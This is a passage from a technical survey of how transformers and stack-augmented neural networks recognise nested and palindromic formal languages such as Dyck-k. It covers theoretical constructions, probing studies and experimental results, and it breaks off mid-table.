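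Strings that pass the separate counts form a language called Shuffle-Dyck. Dyck-2 contains only those in which each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. A pushdown automaton checks this by pushing every opening bracket and popping one for every closing bracket.

Recognising marked palindromes is a special case of recognising Dyck-2. Replacing a and b with ( and [ before the marker and with ) and ] after it, then removing the marker, turns ab#ba into ([]), which is correctly nested, and ab#ab into ([)], which is not. A counter machine that reads its input once in real time cannot recognise marked palindromes, so it cannot recognise Dyck-2 either.

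### Hahn's proof and the later constructions

Transformers at first seemed unable to handle such nesting. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019; journal version 2020) gives the proof mentioned earlier that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognise even Dyck-1 if each head reads only one position.

The proof of Hahn's theorem fixes a few input letters that attract the attention of the heads, so that the heads ignore almost everything else. For example, in a string of 1,000 brackets, the proof can fix the first 200 as ( and the last 200 as ). It then fixes at most another 100, chosen layer by layer to draw the attention of as many heads as possible. At least 500 brackets in the middle remain free, but the transformer's answer depends on only c of them, where c does not grow with the length of the string. When the string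 is long enough, most of the free brackets therefore have no effect on the answer. Changing them can still change whether the string is correctly nested, so the transformer must be wrong about some strings.

Hahn points out that this method works only on languages where fixing a small share of the letters cannot determine the answer. It does not apply to palindromes, because one mismatched pair shows that a string is not a palindrome. Hahn's result is therefore consistent with the two-layer construction described earlier.

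A limit on nesting depth also removes the obstacle. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) study strings with k kinds of bracket nested at most D deep. Any string that starts with D + 1 open brackets is outside this language, so Hahn's argument fails. Yao and colleagues construct a transformer with D + 1 layers that recognises these strings even with hard attention.

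A simple procedure shows why about one layer per level of nesting is enough. In each layer, each unmatched bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbours, and adjacent pairs such as () and [] cancel. On ([][]), the first layer cancels both inner pairs, the second cancels the outer pair, and a third checks that nothing remains. Each layer removes the innermost level of nesting, so D layers can cancel every bracket in any correctly nested string of depth D.

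Yao and colleagues argue that nesting with a depth limit describes natural language better than unlimited nesting. In their experiments, trained transformers generalised to longer strings with nearly perfect accuracy. But a finite automaton can also recognise a language of bounded depth, so this result doesn't show whether transformers can simulate an unlimited stack.

Hayakawa and Sato (2024) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* that a causally masked transformer with five layers can recognise Dyck-k at any depth. It needs a start token but no positional encoding, and its width grows with the logarithm of k. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, and they leave open whether the construction works with ordinary floating-point numbers. Jerad and colleagues cite it as a result about logarithmic precision, which is plausible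 because depths and positions in a string of n tokens take only about log n bits each.

The results are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Attention | Nesting | Other assumptions | Can it recognise the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn, hard attention | One position per head | Unlimited | None on precision | No, not even Dyck-1 |
| Hahn, soft attention | Softmax | Unlimited | Smooth layers | No |
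| Yao and colleagues | One position per head | At most D | D + 1 layers | Yes |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Averages over positions | Unlimited | Unlimited precision, normalised vectors | Yes, with five layers |

Hahn also has a result for softmax that assumes smooth layers, where a small change in input can cause only a proportionally small change in output. Changing one bracket in a string of 1,000 moves the average by 0.002. Smooth layers cannot turn that difference into a clear yes or no, and the difference shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.

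Normalisation removes this limit by rescaling vectors to a standard size. Most transformers do this, and Hayakawa and Sato do it inside the feed-forward network. It turns both (0.002, −0.002) and (0.000002, −0.000002) into (1, −1), so a tiny difference in the average becomes as large as any other, provided that the numbers have enough digits to record it.

### Finding the matching bracket without a stack

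The five-layer transformer can use the nesting depth to calculate where a closing bracket's partner is in the input, while a pushdown automaton finds the partner on top of its stack.

An open bracket raises the depth by one and its partner lowers it again, so the depth just after the open bracket is one greater than the depth just after its partner. Each closing bracket therefore adds one to its own depth and attends to the nearest earlier open bracket with that depth:

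| Position | Bracket in ([]) | Depth | Attends to | Bracket in ([)] | Depth | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | | ( | 1 | |
| 2 | [ | 2 | | [ | 2 | |
| 3 | ] | 1 | [ at 2, same kind | ) | 1 | [ at 2, wrong kind |
| 4 | ) | 0 | ( at 1, same kind | ] | 0 | ( at 1, wrong kind |

In a correctly nested string, a closing bracket's partner is always the nearest earlier open bracket of the same depth, because any open bracket between the two is nested inside them and so has a greater depth. In ()[], both ( and [ have depth 1, but [ is nearer to the final ] and is therefore its partner.

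The layers divide the work as follows:

1. The first layer works out each token's position by averaging a value that is 1 only at the start token, much as RASP works out the length of a string.
2. The second layer computes the depth by averaging.
3. The third layer computes the depth plus one, for closing brackets to use in their search.
4. In the fourth layer, closing brackets attend to their partners, and each position receives a mark for whether its bracket fits.
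5. The fifth layer checks that every mark is good and that the final depth is 0.

Marks after the first mistake in a string may be wrong, but the string is still rejected, because the first mistake is always marked correctly and one marked mistake is enough to reject.

The depths also let us find everything a stack would hold. After `([]{` the depth is 2. The last opening bracket of depth 2 is `{`, the top item of the stack, and the last of depth 1 is `(`, the item below it. The `[` also has depth 2, but it comes earlier and has already been closed. In general, the dth item from the bottom of the stack is the last opening bracket of depth d. A transformer can look up any item this way without pushing or popping, because the whole input remains available.

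The same lookup helps a transformer generate nested strings. To find which closing bracket may come next, the last position attends to the most recent open bracket at the current depth. Hayakawa and Sato prove that three layers can approximate the correct next-token probabilities for Dyck-k to any accuracy, again with a width that grows with log k. In Shuffle-Dyck, the k kinds of bracket do not constrain each other, so any combination of closing brackets may be valid at once. A network then has to distinguish many more cases, and Hayakawa and Sato prove that its width must grow at least as fast as k/log k.

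They also trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens with eight kinds of bracket and tested them on strings of up to 840. Models with positional encoding predicted closing brackets more accurately on the shorter strings than models without it, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the longer ones. The accuracy of models without it fell only slightly. This is some evidence that models can learn a depth-based method that generalises, though 840 tokens is only 20% longer than the training strings. The start token made no noticeable difference.

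The transformers trained in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) similarly concentrated their attention on the correct earlier bracket. When no bracket was open, they attended to the start symbol, so it marked an empty stack. They did better than LSTMs on Dyck languages, except on longer strings of Dyck-2.

### Why some context-free languages seem to need more layers

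By a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, every context-free language can be built from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that some finite automaton accepts, then replacing each bracket with a fixed string. This might suggest that a transformer that handles all Dyck languages can handle every context-free language.

Even-length palindromes, for example, are the Dyck-2 strings in which all open brackets come before all closing ones, with ( and ) replaced by a, and [ and ] replaced by b. The string ([]) becomes abba.

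But a recogniser has to reverse this replacement, which loses information. Given abba, it has to work out which letters stand for open brackets, and four letters allow 16 possibilities. For palindromes, the length of the string determines the answer, since the first half must be open brackets. Other grammars have no such shortcut, and a fixed number of layers may not be enough to find a suitable string of brackets.

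Theorists express this with the class NC1. Its circuits use NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains TC0, and most researchers believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

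Some context-free languages are as hard as anything in NC1. One consists of the logical formulas without variables that are true, such as

T F ∨ F T ∨ ∧

Here each operator follows its two operands, so the formula means (T or F) and (F or T). Counting is enough to check that such a formula is well formed, as with the operator-first expressions described earlier. Its truth is harder to determine because the value of ∧ depends on both ∨ operators, which in longer formulas depend on other operators. Jerad and colleagues point out that if a fixed-depth transformer could recognise the true formulas, TC0 would equal NC1.

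The conjecture does not make palindromes hard for fixed-depth transformers. They are in AC0, far below the languages that it concerns.

### Recognising every context-free language with more layers

A transformer that repeats the same layers can take more steps on longer inputs without more weights. Jerad and colleagues prove that about log N repetitions are enough to evaluate any formula of length N in the notation above, with no extra tokens.

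If the operators form a balanced tree, each repetition can evaluate one level. For a long chain, the transformer also needs to combine operators before all their operands are available. It can do this because an operator with one known operand has a simple effect on the other. For example, "x or F" is always x, and "x and F" is always F. Combining neighbouring operators halves the length of the chain each round, so a chain of 1,000 operators takes about ten rounds.

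The theorem for all context-free languages also relies on halving. A derivation can be as deep as the string is long. For example, the derivation of a 1,000-letter palindrome is a chain of 500 uses of rules such as S → aSa, one inside the other. Working outwards from the middle would take a machine 500 steps. It can instead cut the derivation halfway along, which leaves two pieces: the inner 500 letters, and the outer 250 letters on each side with a gap between them. It can check both pieces in parallel and cut each of them again. Every derivation can be cut into pieces at most half the size of the whole, so about log N rounds are enough.

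The transformer does not have the derivation in advance, so it has to try all possible cuts at once, which it does with padding tokens. A piece of the string has two ends, so there are about N² possible pieces. A piece with a gap has four ends, so there are about N⁴ of these, each with about N² possible places to cut, for a total of about N⁶ combinations.

Unambiguous grammars, in which each string has at most one derivation, need fewer padding tokens. The algorithm first marks single letters that a rule can produce, then longer pieces that a rule can build from marked ones. Because the grammar is unambiguous, at most one chain of these steps links any two pieces in a given round. The transformer can therefore decide which pieces to mark by evaluating a formula of "or" operators, which takes log N layers. It needs about log N rounds, so it uses log² N layers in all. The padding falls to N³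 tokens because each token now represents a pair of pieces that share one end.

A linear grammar has at most one placeholder on the right-hand side of each rule. The grammar for palindromes is linear and unambiguous. In the form Jerad and colleagues use, S → aSa becomes two rules, S → aX and X → Sa, so each step removes one letter from one end. On abba, the transformer processes abba, then bba, then bb, then b. At every step, one of the two pieces is a single letter, which is already marked, so one round is enough. This takes log N layers and N² padding tokens.

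| Grammar | Repeated layers | Padding tokens, some heads unmasked | Padding tokens, all heads causally masked | Order of magnitude for 100 letters, some heads unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log N | N⁶ | N⁷ | One trillion |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ | N⁴ | One million |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | N³ | Ten thousand |

These figures are upper bounds, and some languages need far fewer layers and much less padding. For palindromes, the hard-attention construction needs only two layers and no padding. The general theorem uses about log N layers and N² padding tokens, but it covers every language in the class, including those with no such direct method. These proofs do not establish whether general context-free recognition needs N⁶ padding tokens with log N layers. The researchers call that much padding potentially impractical. When they trained transformers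 with repeated layers and only N padding tokens, accuracy improved by a few points at most on most languages.

### Counters inside trained transformers

The constructions show what a transformer could do with suitable weights. To find out what training produces, researchers look for the nesting depth in the network's internal vectors, often with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the string, here the nesting depth, from the vector at each token. If it succeeds, the vector contains that information.

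*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) applies this method to transformers trained on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-Dyck with several kinds of bracket. For Shuffle-Dyck, a separate probe predicts the depth of each kind. The probes were highly accurate, even the linear ones, which only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Accuracy stayed close to chance on control tasks, which check whether a probe is memorising its training data.

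The probes did better on Shuffle-Dyck than on Dyck-1, and better still with more kinds of bracket, probably because each count then changes less often. In Dyck-1 the depth changes at every token, but with six kinds of bracket a given count changes only about once in six tokens. So the higher accuracy does not show that the models trained on more kinds of bracket count better.

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tests whether the model uses depth information by removing it. A linear probe for depth yields a direction v, and subtracting the part of each vector that lies along v removes the information the probe uses. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector is (4, 2), the part along v is 4v, and subtracting it leaves (1.6, −1.2). When Singh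 did this while the model was running, the model's accuracy at predicting sequences collapsed almost completely.

The model therefore depends on that direction, and removing it gives much stronger evidence of this than a probe alone. However, the direction may also carry other information that the model needs, so removing it could damage more than the depth.

The languages used in both papers need only counters, although the papers describe their findings as stack representations. Dyck-1 needs one counter, and Shuffle-Dyck needs several but doesn't require tracking the order in which different kinds of bracket opened, so a model could solve it and still accept ([)]. To test for an ordered stack, an experiment would have to use a language such as Dyck-2 or marked palindromes and check whether the vectors encode the items below the top of the stack as well as the depth. Even a positive result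 would be hard to interpret, because a transformer that uses depth as an address can look up the same items in the input when it needs them.

Work on richer grammars suggests that transformers use something closer to a table of pieces of the string than a stack. Jerad and colleagues describe probing experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), who found that transformers trained on context-free grammars encode which placeholder can produce which stretch of the string, and that attention combines the results for shorter stretches into results for longer ones. The padding tokens in the theorems above hold the same kind of information.

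## Networks with an added stack or tape

A pushdown automaton recognises marked palindromes such as ab#ba with a few rules, while a recurrent network with a fixed-size state fails once the first half is long enough. The obvious remedy is to give the network a stack, but it is difficult to train the network to use it.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, so it needs an error that changes a little when a weight does. With ordinary stack actions, a small change in a weight usually leaves the error unchanged. Suppose a network pushes when a certain number in its state is above 0 and pops otherwise, and that the number is −0.3 on a letter that the network should push. Raising it to −0.2 is a step in the right direction, but the network still pops, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero.

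### Blending push and pop

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, replace the choice with a blend. After each letter, the network applies softmax to numbers computed from its hidden state. This gives three weights that add up to one, for pushing, popping and keeping the stack as it is. The new stack is the average, with these weights, of the stacks that the three actions would produce. If s[i] is the ith item from the top before the step, then

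new s[i] = push · s[i − 1] + pop · s[i + 1] + keep · s[i]

where s[0] stands for the new item. A change in the push weight from 0.90 to 0.91 now changes every item slightly, so the error changes too.

Suppose that the stack holds b on top of a, the next letter is b, and the weights are 0.9 for push, 0.1 for pop and 0 for keep:

| Place | Old stack | After a push | After a pop | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
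| Top | b | b | a | 0.9 b + 0.1 a |
| Second | a | b | empty | 0.9 b |
| Third | empty | a | empty | 0.9 a |

Each letter here is a vector, and an empty place is a vector of zeros. Joulin and Mikolov instead store single numbers and use several stacks in parallel.

They trained their networks to predict the next letter in a stream of strings such as a^n b^2n, with n below 20, and tested them with n up to 60. On that language, a simple recurrent network was right for 23% of the lengths, an LSTM for 75% and the network with stacks for all of them. They also ran a trained network with two stacks on six a's followed by twelve b's. The first stack pushed for each a and popped for each b, while the second kept pushing until the first was empty. Early in the run of b's, the second stack pushed a distinctive value, 0.56, which returned to the top exactly at the last b.

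They also tested marked palindromes such as 12=21. The network with stacks learned a method that worked on longer strings, but the simple recurrent network and the LSTM did not. Gradient descent alone was often not enough for the harder patterns, so they restarted training from many random settings.

### Why errors build up

*Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) shows, by expanding the formula, that a blended stack is a weighted average over every possible sequence of actions. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its actions. A marked palindrome with 50 letters on each side takes 50 pushes and 50 pops. If the network gives each correct action a weight of 0.99, the correct sequence has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The remaining weight goes to sequences with at least one mistake, most of which bring up the wrong letter or an empty place. If each correct action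 has a weight of 0.999 instead, about the same loss occurs after 1,000 actions.

Joulin and Mikolov found that rounding the network's decisions to definite actions at test time partly solves the problem. On strings of the form a^n b^m c^(n+m), rounding raised the network's score from 43% to 100%. Rounding helps only if the correct action already has the largest weight.

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, clean up the stack itself after every step. They represent each letter by a vector with a single 1 and pass each blended number x through the function

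1 / (1 + exp(−H(x − 1/2)))

With H = 20, 0.9 becomes 0.9997 and 0.1 becomes 0.0003, so errors shrink before the next step can enlarge them. The researchers prove that, if H is large enough, such a network can approximate a given deterministic pushdown automaton as closely as desired on strings of any length. Its numbers need only finite precision, but its stack still has to grow with the string. They set the weights by copying the automaton's rules, so the theorem covers only what the network can compute, not whether training would find those weights.

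### From the first neural stack to tapes

Das, Giles and Sun introduced the first recurrent network with an external stack in 1992, according to *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019). *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (2017), a University of Maryland technical report, describes such a network. Its stack stores continuous amounts, so gradient descent can train the network and the stack together. A rounding procedure then extracts an ordinary pushdown automaton from the trained network. According to the report, such automata can be shown to match the grammars that generated the training strings.

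A tape gives a network more freedom than a stack does. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues introduced the Neural Turing Machine, which uses attention to choose where in an external memory to read and write. It learned simple tasks such as copying and sorting. But Suzgun and colleagues point out that having so many ways to use the memory makes the network difficult to train, and several later papers tried to fix the network's instability. Joulin and Mikolov also found that a list with a reading head that could move one place left or right was less stable than their stack.

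Suzgun and colleagues tested recurrent networks and LSTMs with stacks, and a network with a much simpler tape. The tape has 104 places, and the network always reads and writes at the first one. Its five actions are to rotate the contents in either direction, to shift them in either direction and lose the item at the end, or to leave them in place. The researchers trained the networks on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted the set of possible next symbols at every step. The plain LSTM averaged 1.4% of strings correct, and the best stack network averaged 99.99%. The tape network was less consistent but nearly perfect in its median run.

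Palindromes were harder for the networks to learn. The researchers first used different letters in the two halves, as in abc#zyx, where x matches a, y matches b and z matches c. One version of the stack network averaged 60%, with 100% in its median run and 0% in its worst. Then they used the same letters in both halves, as in abc#cba, and only 3 of 90 runs succeeded. Those three runs show that suitable weights existed, but training failed to find them in the other 87. When the researchers widened each memory item from one number to five, the networks learned the language almost perfectly. They suspect that the repeated letters had confused the networks in the second half and trapped training in poor solutions.

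### Following every branch at once

All these stacks work best when the string itself shows what to do next, but nothing in an unmarked palindrome shows where the middle is. After reading abb, a machine may still be pushing, with bba on its stack, or it may have started matching after ab and popped one b, leaving only a. If the next letter is a, the first branch must push it and the second must pop. A blended stack has only one set of weights for each letter and applies it to both branches. DuSell and Chiang prove that it behaves like a weak pushdown automaton with one state and one kind of stack symbol, so neither the state nor the top of the stack can direct the branching.

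Their nondeterministic stack, which they first attached to recurrent networks, simulates an automaton with several states and symbols. At each letter, the network gives a weight to every possible move from each combination of state and top symbol. For unmarked palindromes they use two states and three stack symbols, which makes 84 weights per letter. The network can then give high weights to both "if still pushing, push a" and "if matching with a on top, pop". A branch whose top symbol does not match gets a weight close to zero, which effectively removes it.

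The network reads from the stack how much of the total weight lies in each combination of state and top symbol, along with the average vector on top. After abb, some of the weight lies in "matching, with a on top", so the network can predict that an a may complete the palindrome.

In general the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the string, but many branches share parts. DuSell and Chiang use Bernard Lang's 1974 algorithm. For each pair of positions i and t, it stores the total weight of all the ways an item pushed just after position i can be on top at position t. When a pop uncovers an earlier item, the algorithm joins two shorter stretches of the computation and adds up the results for every place where they could meet. A string of n letters has about n² pairs, with up to n meeting places for each, so the time grows as n³ and the memory as n². Because the simulated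 automaton is nondeterministic, this stack is powerful enough for every context-free language.

### Stack attention

DuSell and Chiang also put both kinds of stack inside a transformer. In one layer, a stack replaces the attention heads. The layer uses each position's vector to compute an item to push and a set of action weights, runs the stack from left to right, and returns the reading at each position. This layer averages over sequences of stack actions, whereas ordinary attention averages over earlier tokens.

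Five-layer transformers with a stack in the third layer were trained as language models on 10,000 strings of 40 to 80 symbols. On marked palindromes, the blended stack learned to push before the #, do nothing at the # and pop after it. On unmarked palindromes, the plain transformer and the blended stack both did poorly, and the nondeterministic stack did better than either with about a fifth fewer weights. Predicting where an unmarked string may end amounts to testing whether each prefix is a palindrome.

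The nondeterministic transformer did badly on marked palindromes and Dyck-2 when the strings were longer than those in training. An LSTM with the same kind of stack did better on longer strings and on unmarked palindromes.

Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, keep the ordinary attention and add a stack as a third part of each layer. Their stack stores no copies of the items. It records only which position is on top, as a set of attention weights. Here is an example with three pushes:

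| Step | Action | Stack, top first | Position on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push a | a | 1 |
| 2 | Push b | ba | 2 |
| 3 | Push c | cba | 3 |
| 4 | Pop | ba | 2 |
| 5 | Keep | ba | 2 |
| 6 | Pop | a | 1 |

To pop, the layer looks up what was on top just before the current top item arrived. At step 6 the top item came from position 2, and at step 1 position 1 was on top, so position 1 is on top again. When the weights are not exactly 0 or 1, the layer averages these lookups over all positions. For N tokens this takes N² steps and storage for N² numbers. A blended stack that stores whole vectors of d numbers needs d times as much storage.

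Li and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 100. Adding a stack raised accuracy on reversing a string from 55%, little better than guessing, to 100%. On simulating a series of pushes and pops, it raised accuracy from about 50% to 93%. The stack hardly helped on two tasks that involve arithmetic with remainders, where accuracy stayed near 30% and 20%. Recurrent networks with Joulin and Mikolov's stack reached about 90% on both. Li and colleagues suspect that their transformer, like the state-space models described earlier, cannot count in cycles.

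### Results on ordinary text

The gains on formal languages mostly disappeared on English. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The two studies used different models, and their figures are not comparable.

| Study | Model and text | Without a stack | With a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
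| DuSell and Chiang | Blended stack, Penn Treebank | 92.8 | 98.7 |
| DuSell and Chiang | Nondeterministic stack, Penn Treebank | 92.8 | 88.5 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 trained from scratch, Penn Treebank | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 trained from scratch, WikiText-2 | 191.0 | 206.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2, Penn Treebank | 21.3 | 32.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 29.3 | 55.0 |

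The stack helped GPT-2 only when the model trained from scratch on the smaller of the two collections, not on WikiText-2, and it made pretrained models much worse. Li and colleagues conclude that a built-in preference for nested structure helps when data are scarce and matters less as data grow. They add that a good statistical language model does not need to be higher in the Chomsky hierarchy.

DuSell and Chiang also tried German-to-English translation with models of three sizes. The nondeterministic stack scored below the plain transformer at every size, and the blended stack beat it only at the middle size. They consider three explanations: natural text may contain few deep nestings, plain transformers of this size may already learn the nesting there is, or training may fail to find weights that use the stack well. Their experiments don't show which is correct.

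### Preisach attention

Frydrych (2026), in *Preisach Attention*, proposes a layer whose memory comes from a model of magnets. The layer turns its input into a signal, a sequence of single numbers, and passes it to many relays. Each relay switches on when the signal rises to its upper threshold, switches off when the signal falls to its lower threshold, and otherwise stays as it was. The output is a weighted sum of the relays. Only the signal's peaks and dips affect this sum, and a new high peak erases the lower peaks before it. Frydrych uses this erasure to imitate popping and argues that one layer with four heads can simulate a machine with two stacks, and so any Turing machine.

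The proof fails at the push. Each letter has a numerical code that gets smaller with the height of the stack, and to push a letter the layer emits a value just above the code and then one just below it. Suppose the codes for a and b are 8 and 7 at the first level, 5 and 4 at the second, and 2 and 1 at the third. The layer then produces these signals:

- Pushing a, b, a gives 8.1, 7.9, 4.1, 3.9, 2.1, 1.9.
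- Pushing a, a, a gives 8.1, 7.9, 5.1, 4.9, 2.1, 1.9.

Both signals fall all the way from 8.1 to 1.9, so they leave every relay in the same position, and the middle letter is lost. A finite automaton fails in the same way, because two different first halves can leave it in the same state. It seems possible to fix this by making the dips rise while the peaks fall, as in 8, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, because then every value is a turning point.

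Even a repaired proof would rest on strong assumptions:

- **Depth.** The layer runs once for every step of the simulated machine and rereads its own output. Ordinary transformers with unlimited steps and enough precision can simulate Turing machines too, so a single layer is less of an advantage than it sounds.
- **Precision.** Frydrych allows a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough if the stacks never grow taller than the input is long. A Turing machine may need far more space than that.
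- **Size.** The codes require a maximum height fixed in advance. The relay thresholds also lie on a grid, so taller stacks need a finer grid and more weights. A layer with a fixed grid has finitely many relay settings and hence a finite memory.
- **Heads.** One step of the argument uses a number of heads that grows with the height of the stack, although the theorem allows only four.

The theorem also relies on a head that reads the input by position, which the paper proves elsewhere that these layers cannot do. The paper contains no experiments. Because a relay switches abruptly, training one would require a smooth approximation, as with push and pop.

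### Why large language models do without stacks

Li and colleagues observe that few successful large language models have a built-in preference for syntactic structure. One likely reason is training speed. A transformer trains quickly because it can compute attention for all positions in a layer at the same time. But the contents of a stack after letter 100 depend on its contents after letter 99, so a simple implementation has to process the text in order.

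DuSell and Chiang measured the cost on the Penn Treebank, using the same graphics processor for all three models:

| Model | Sentences per second | Minutes per pass through the data | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 859 | 0.8 | 394 MB |
| With a blended stack | 345 | 1.9 | 397 MB |
| With a nondeterministic stack | 27 | 24.3 | 1.91 GB |

The nondeterministic model was about 32 times slower than the plain one, although only one of its five layers had a stack and it read single sentences. Because its running time grows with the cube of the input length, long documents would take far longer to process. For the translation experiment, the researchers had to leave out all sentences longer than 150 characters.

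Better programs could reduce the computing time. In a transformer, the earlier layers produce the action weights for all positions at once, so a program could process short stretches of text in parallel and then join them. DuSell and Chiang calculate that, with enough processors, this method would run the nondeterministic stack in time proportional to n log n, whereas their own program takes time proportional to n². Li and colleagues note that the whole model can run in parallel if the correct stack actions are known in advance, for example from a parsed text.

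*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) adds stacks to simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, and trains the combined networks without examples of correct stack actions. *StackTrans* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger models, with 360 million to seven billion weights. It places blended stacks between the transformer layers, so the attention is unchanged and still works with the fast software that large models rely on. Each stack has a fixed size, and anything pushed off the bottom is lost. Reading only the top item made training unstable in early trials, so the network reads a weighted average of the whole stack.

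A stack of fixed size is a finite memory, though the model's attention can still reach the earlier letters. The design scored 100% on the reversal task, against 55% for a plain transformer, and 100% on parity, against 50%. Zhang and colleagues also report better results than plain transformers on ordinary language. Their smallest model, trained on about a trillion tokens, matched or beat openly available models with two to three times as many weights. This is the strongest evidence that stacks can help at scale, but the larger models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that feeding the stack in the order of the text conflicts with parallel training.

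Attention also makes a stack less necessary, because a transformer can use the nesting depth to look up the top item in the input.

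## What trained networks learn on palindromes and reversal

A two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights can recognise palindromes. To find out whether gradient descent reaches such weights, researchers train a network on short strings and test it on longer ones.

### Reversing a string

Delétang and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with the 20,910 models mentioned earlier. They trained networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 letters and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. Each network trained for a million steps on batches of 128 newly generated strings, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the failures. They trained every network from ten random starting points and reported the best score, because they wanted to know whether the network could learn the right method at all.

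| Task | Recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a string twice | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 100% |

The score is the share of letters that the network gets right, averaged over all the test lengths. Guessing scores 50%, so a score near 62% is not much better. A network that got 40 letters of every string right and guessed the rest would score 83% on strings of 60 letters and 54% on strings of 500, and would average 60.9% over all lengths from 41 to 500. The three networks without a stack or tape all scored near 62%. The scores do not show which letters they got right, but they are what we would expect from networks that could handle only about as many letters as they had seen in training.

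The network with a stack learned the method that a person would write down. It pushes each letter until the first blank token appears, then pops one letter for each blank. Its choice of action depends mostly on the token it has just read and hardly at all on its own previous state. The rule "push on a letter, pop on a blank" does not mention the length of the string, so it works on 500 letters as well as on 40, provided that the stack is tall enough. (The researchers gave the stack 128 places in training and more for the longer tests.)

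The network with a stack did hardly better than guessing when it had to write a string twice, as the theory of pushdown automata predicts. The network with a tape learned to write the string down, jump back to the beginning and read it out.

The transformer in this experiment could attend to every letter of the input, and reversing a string takes two short definitions in RASP. But the transformer did not learn a way of looking up the letters that worked at new lengths. Delétang and colleagues conclude that transformers fail because they have no memory that can grow. That explanation fits the recurrent network and the LSTM, whose states have a fixed size, but not this transformer.

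### Recognising palindromes

Butoi and colleagues object that reversal does not test recognition. Delétang and colleagues had considered alternatives, including training networks to predict the next letter, but for palindromes the right probabilities depend on the length. The second letter of a palindrome that starts with a must be a if the palindrome has two letters, but is equally likely to be a or b if it has three. A network that has learned the probabilities for short strings will give the wrong ones for long strings, even if it has learned the palindrome rule perfectly.

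Butoi and colleagues trained networks directly as recognisers on 18 languages. For each language they trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them in the language, and tested on strings of up to 500. All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 weights. In the table, "average" is the mean score of ten runs with the training objective that worked best. "Best" is the highest score among forty runs in which the researchers also used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training.

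| Language | | Transformer | Recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked palindromes, ww^R | Average | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| | Best | 63% | 81% | 88% |
| Marked palindromes, w#w^R | Average | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| | Best | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Marked copies, w#w | Average | 63% | 76% | 69% |
| | Best | 86% | 95% | 95% |

The transformer did worst throughout, although in theory it is the only one of the three that can look back at the first half. It did well on short strings. One transformer trained on unmarked palindromes correctly classified about 97% of new strings of up to 40 letters, but about 55% of the full test set. Strings of up to 40 letters make up about 8% of that set, so its accuracy on the longer ones must have been close to 50%.

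This transformer used causal masking and gave its answer at the last letter, with no blank tokens afterwards, so, as explained earlier, only the last position could look up mirrored letters. With five layers of eight heads, that position can look up 40 letters if each head looks up one, which is enough for the training strings but not for strings of 500 letters. The transformer's failure on unmarked palindromes is therefore weak evidence about transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string. The marker removes the limit on lookups because every position after the # can look up its mirrored letter.

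The scores for marked palindromes are higher, but they are almost the same as the scores for marked copies, which belong to a harder class in the Chomsky hierarchy and cannot be handled with a stack. This suggests that the networks were using something the two languages have in common.

### What a crude check would score

Half of the wrong strings in this test are random, and half are correct strings with a few random edits. Knowing this, we can estimate what a network would score if it checked only some superficial feature. The figures that follow are these estimates, not results from the paper.

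The simplest check for unmarked palindromes is whether the length is even. It accepts every correct string and rejects the half of the random strings that have odd length. Of the edited strings, half have one edit, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on, and each edit is equally likely to insert, delete or replace a letter. A single edit therefore changes an even length to an odd one two times in three. Two edits do so four times in nine, because exactly one of them must be an insertion or deletion. Over all the cases, about 57% of the edited strings have odd length. The check thus rejects about 54% of all the wrong strings, and its accuracy is halfway between 100% and 54%, or about 77%.

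The same method gives estimates for other checks:

| Language | What the network checks | Estimated accuracy | Observed score nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
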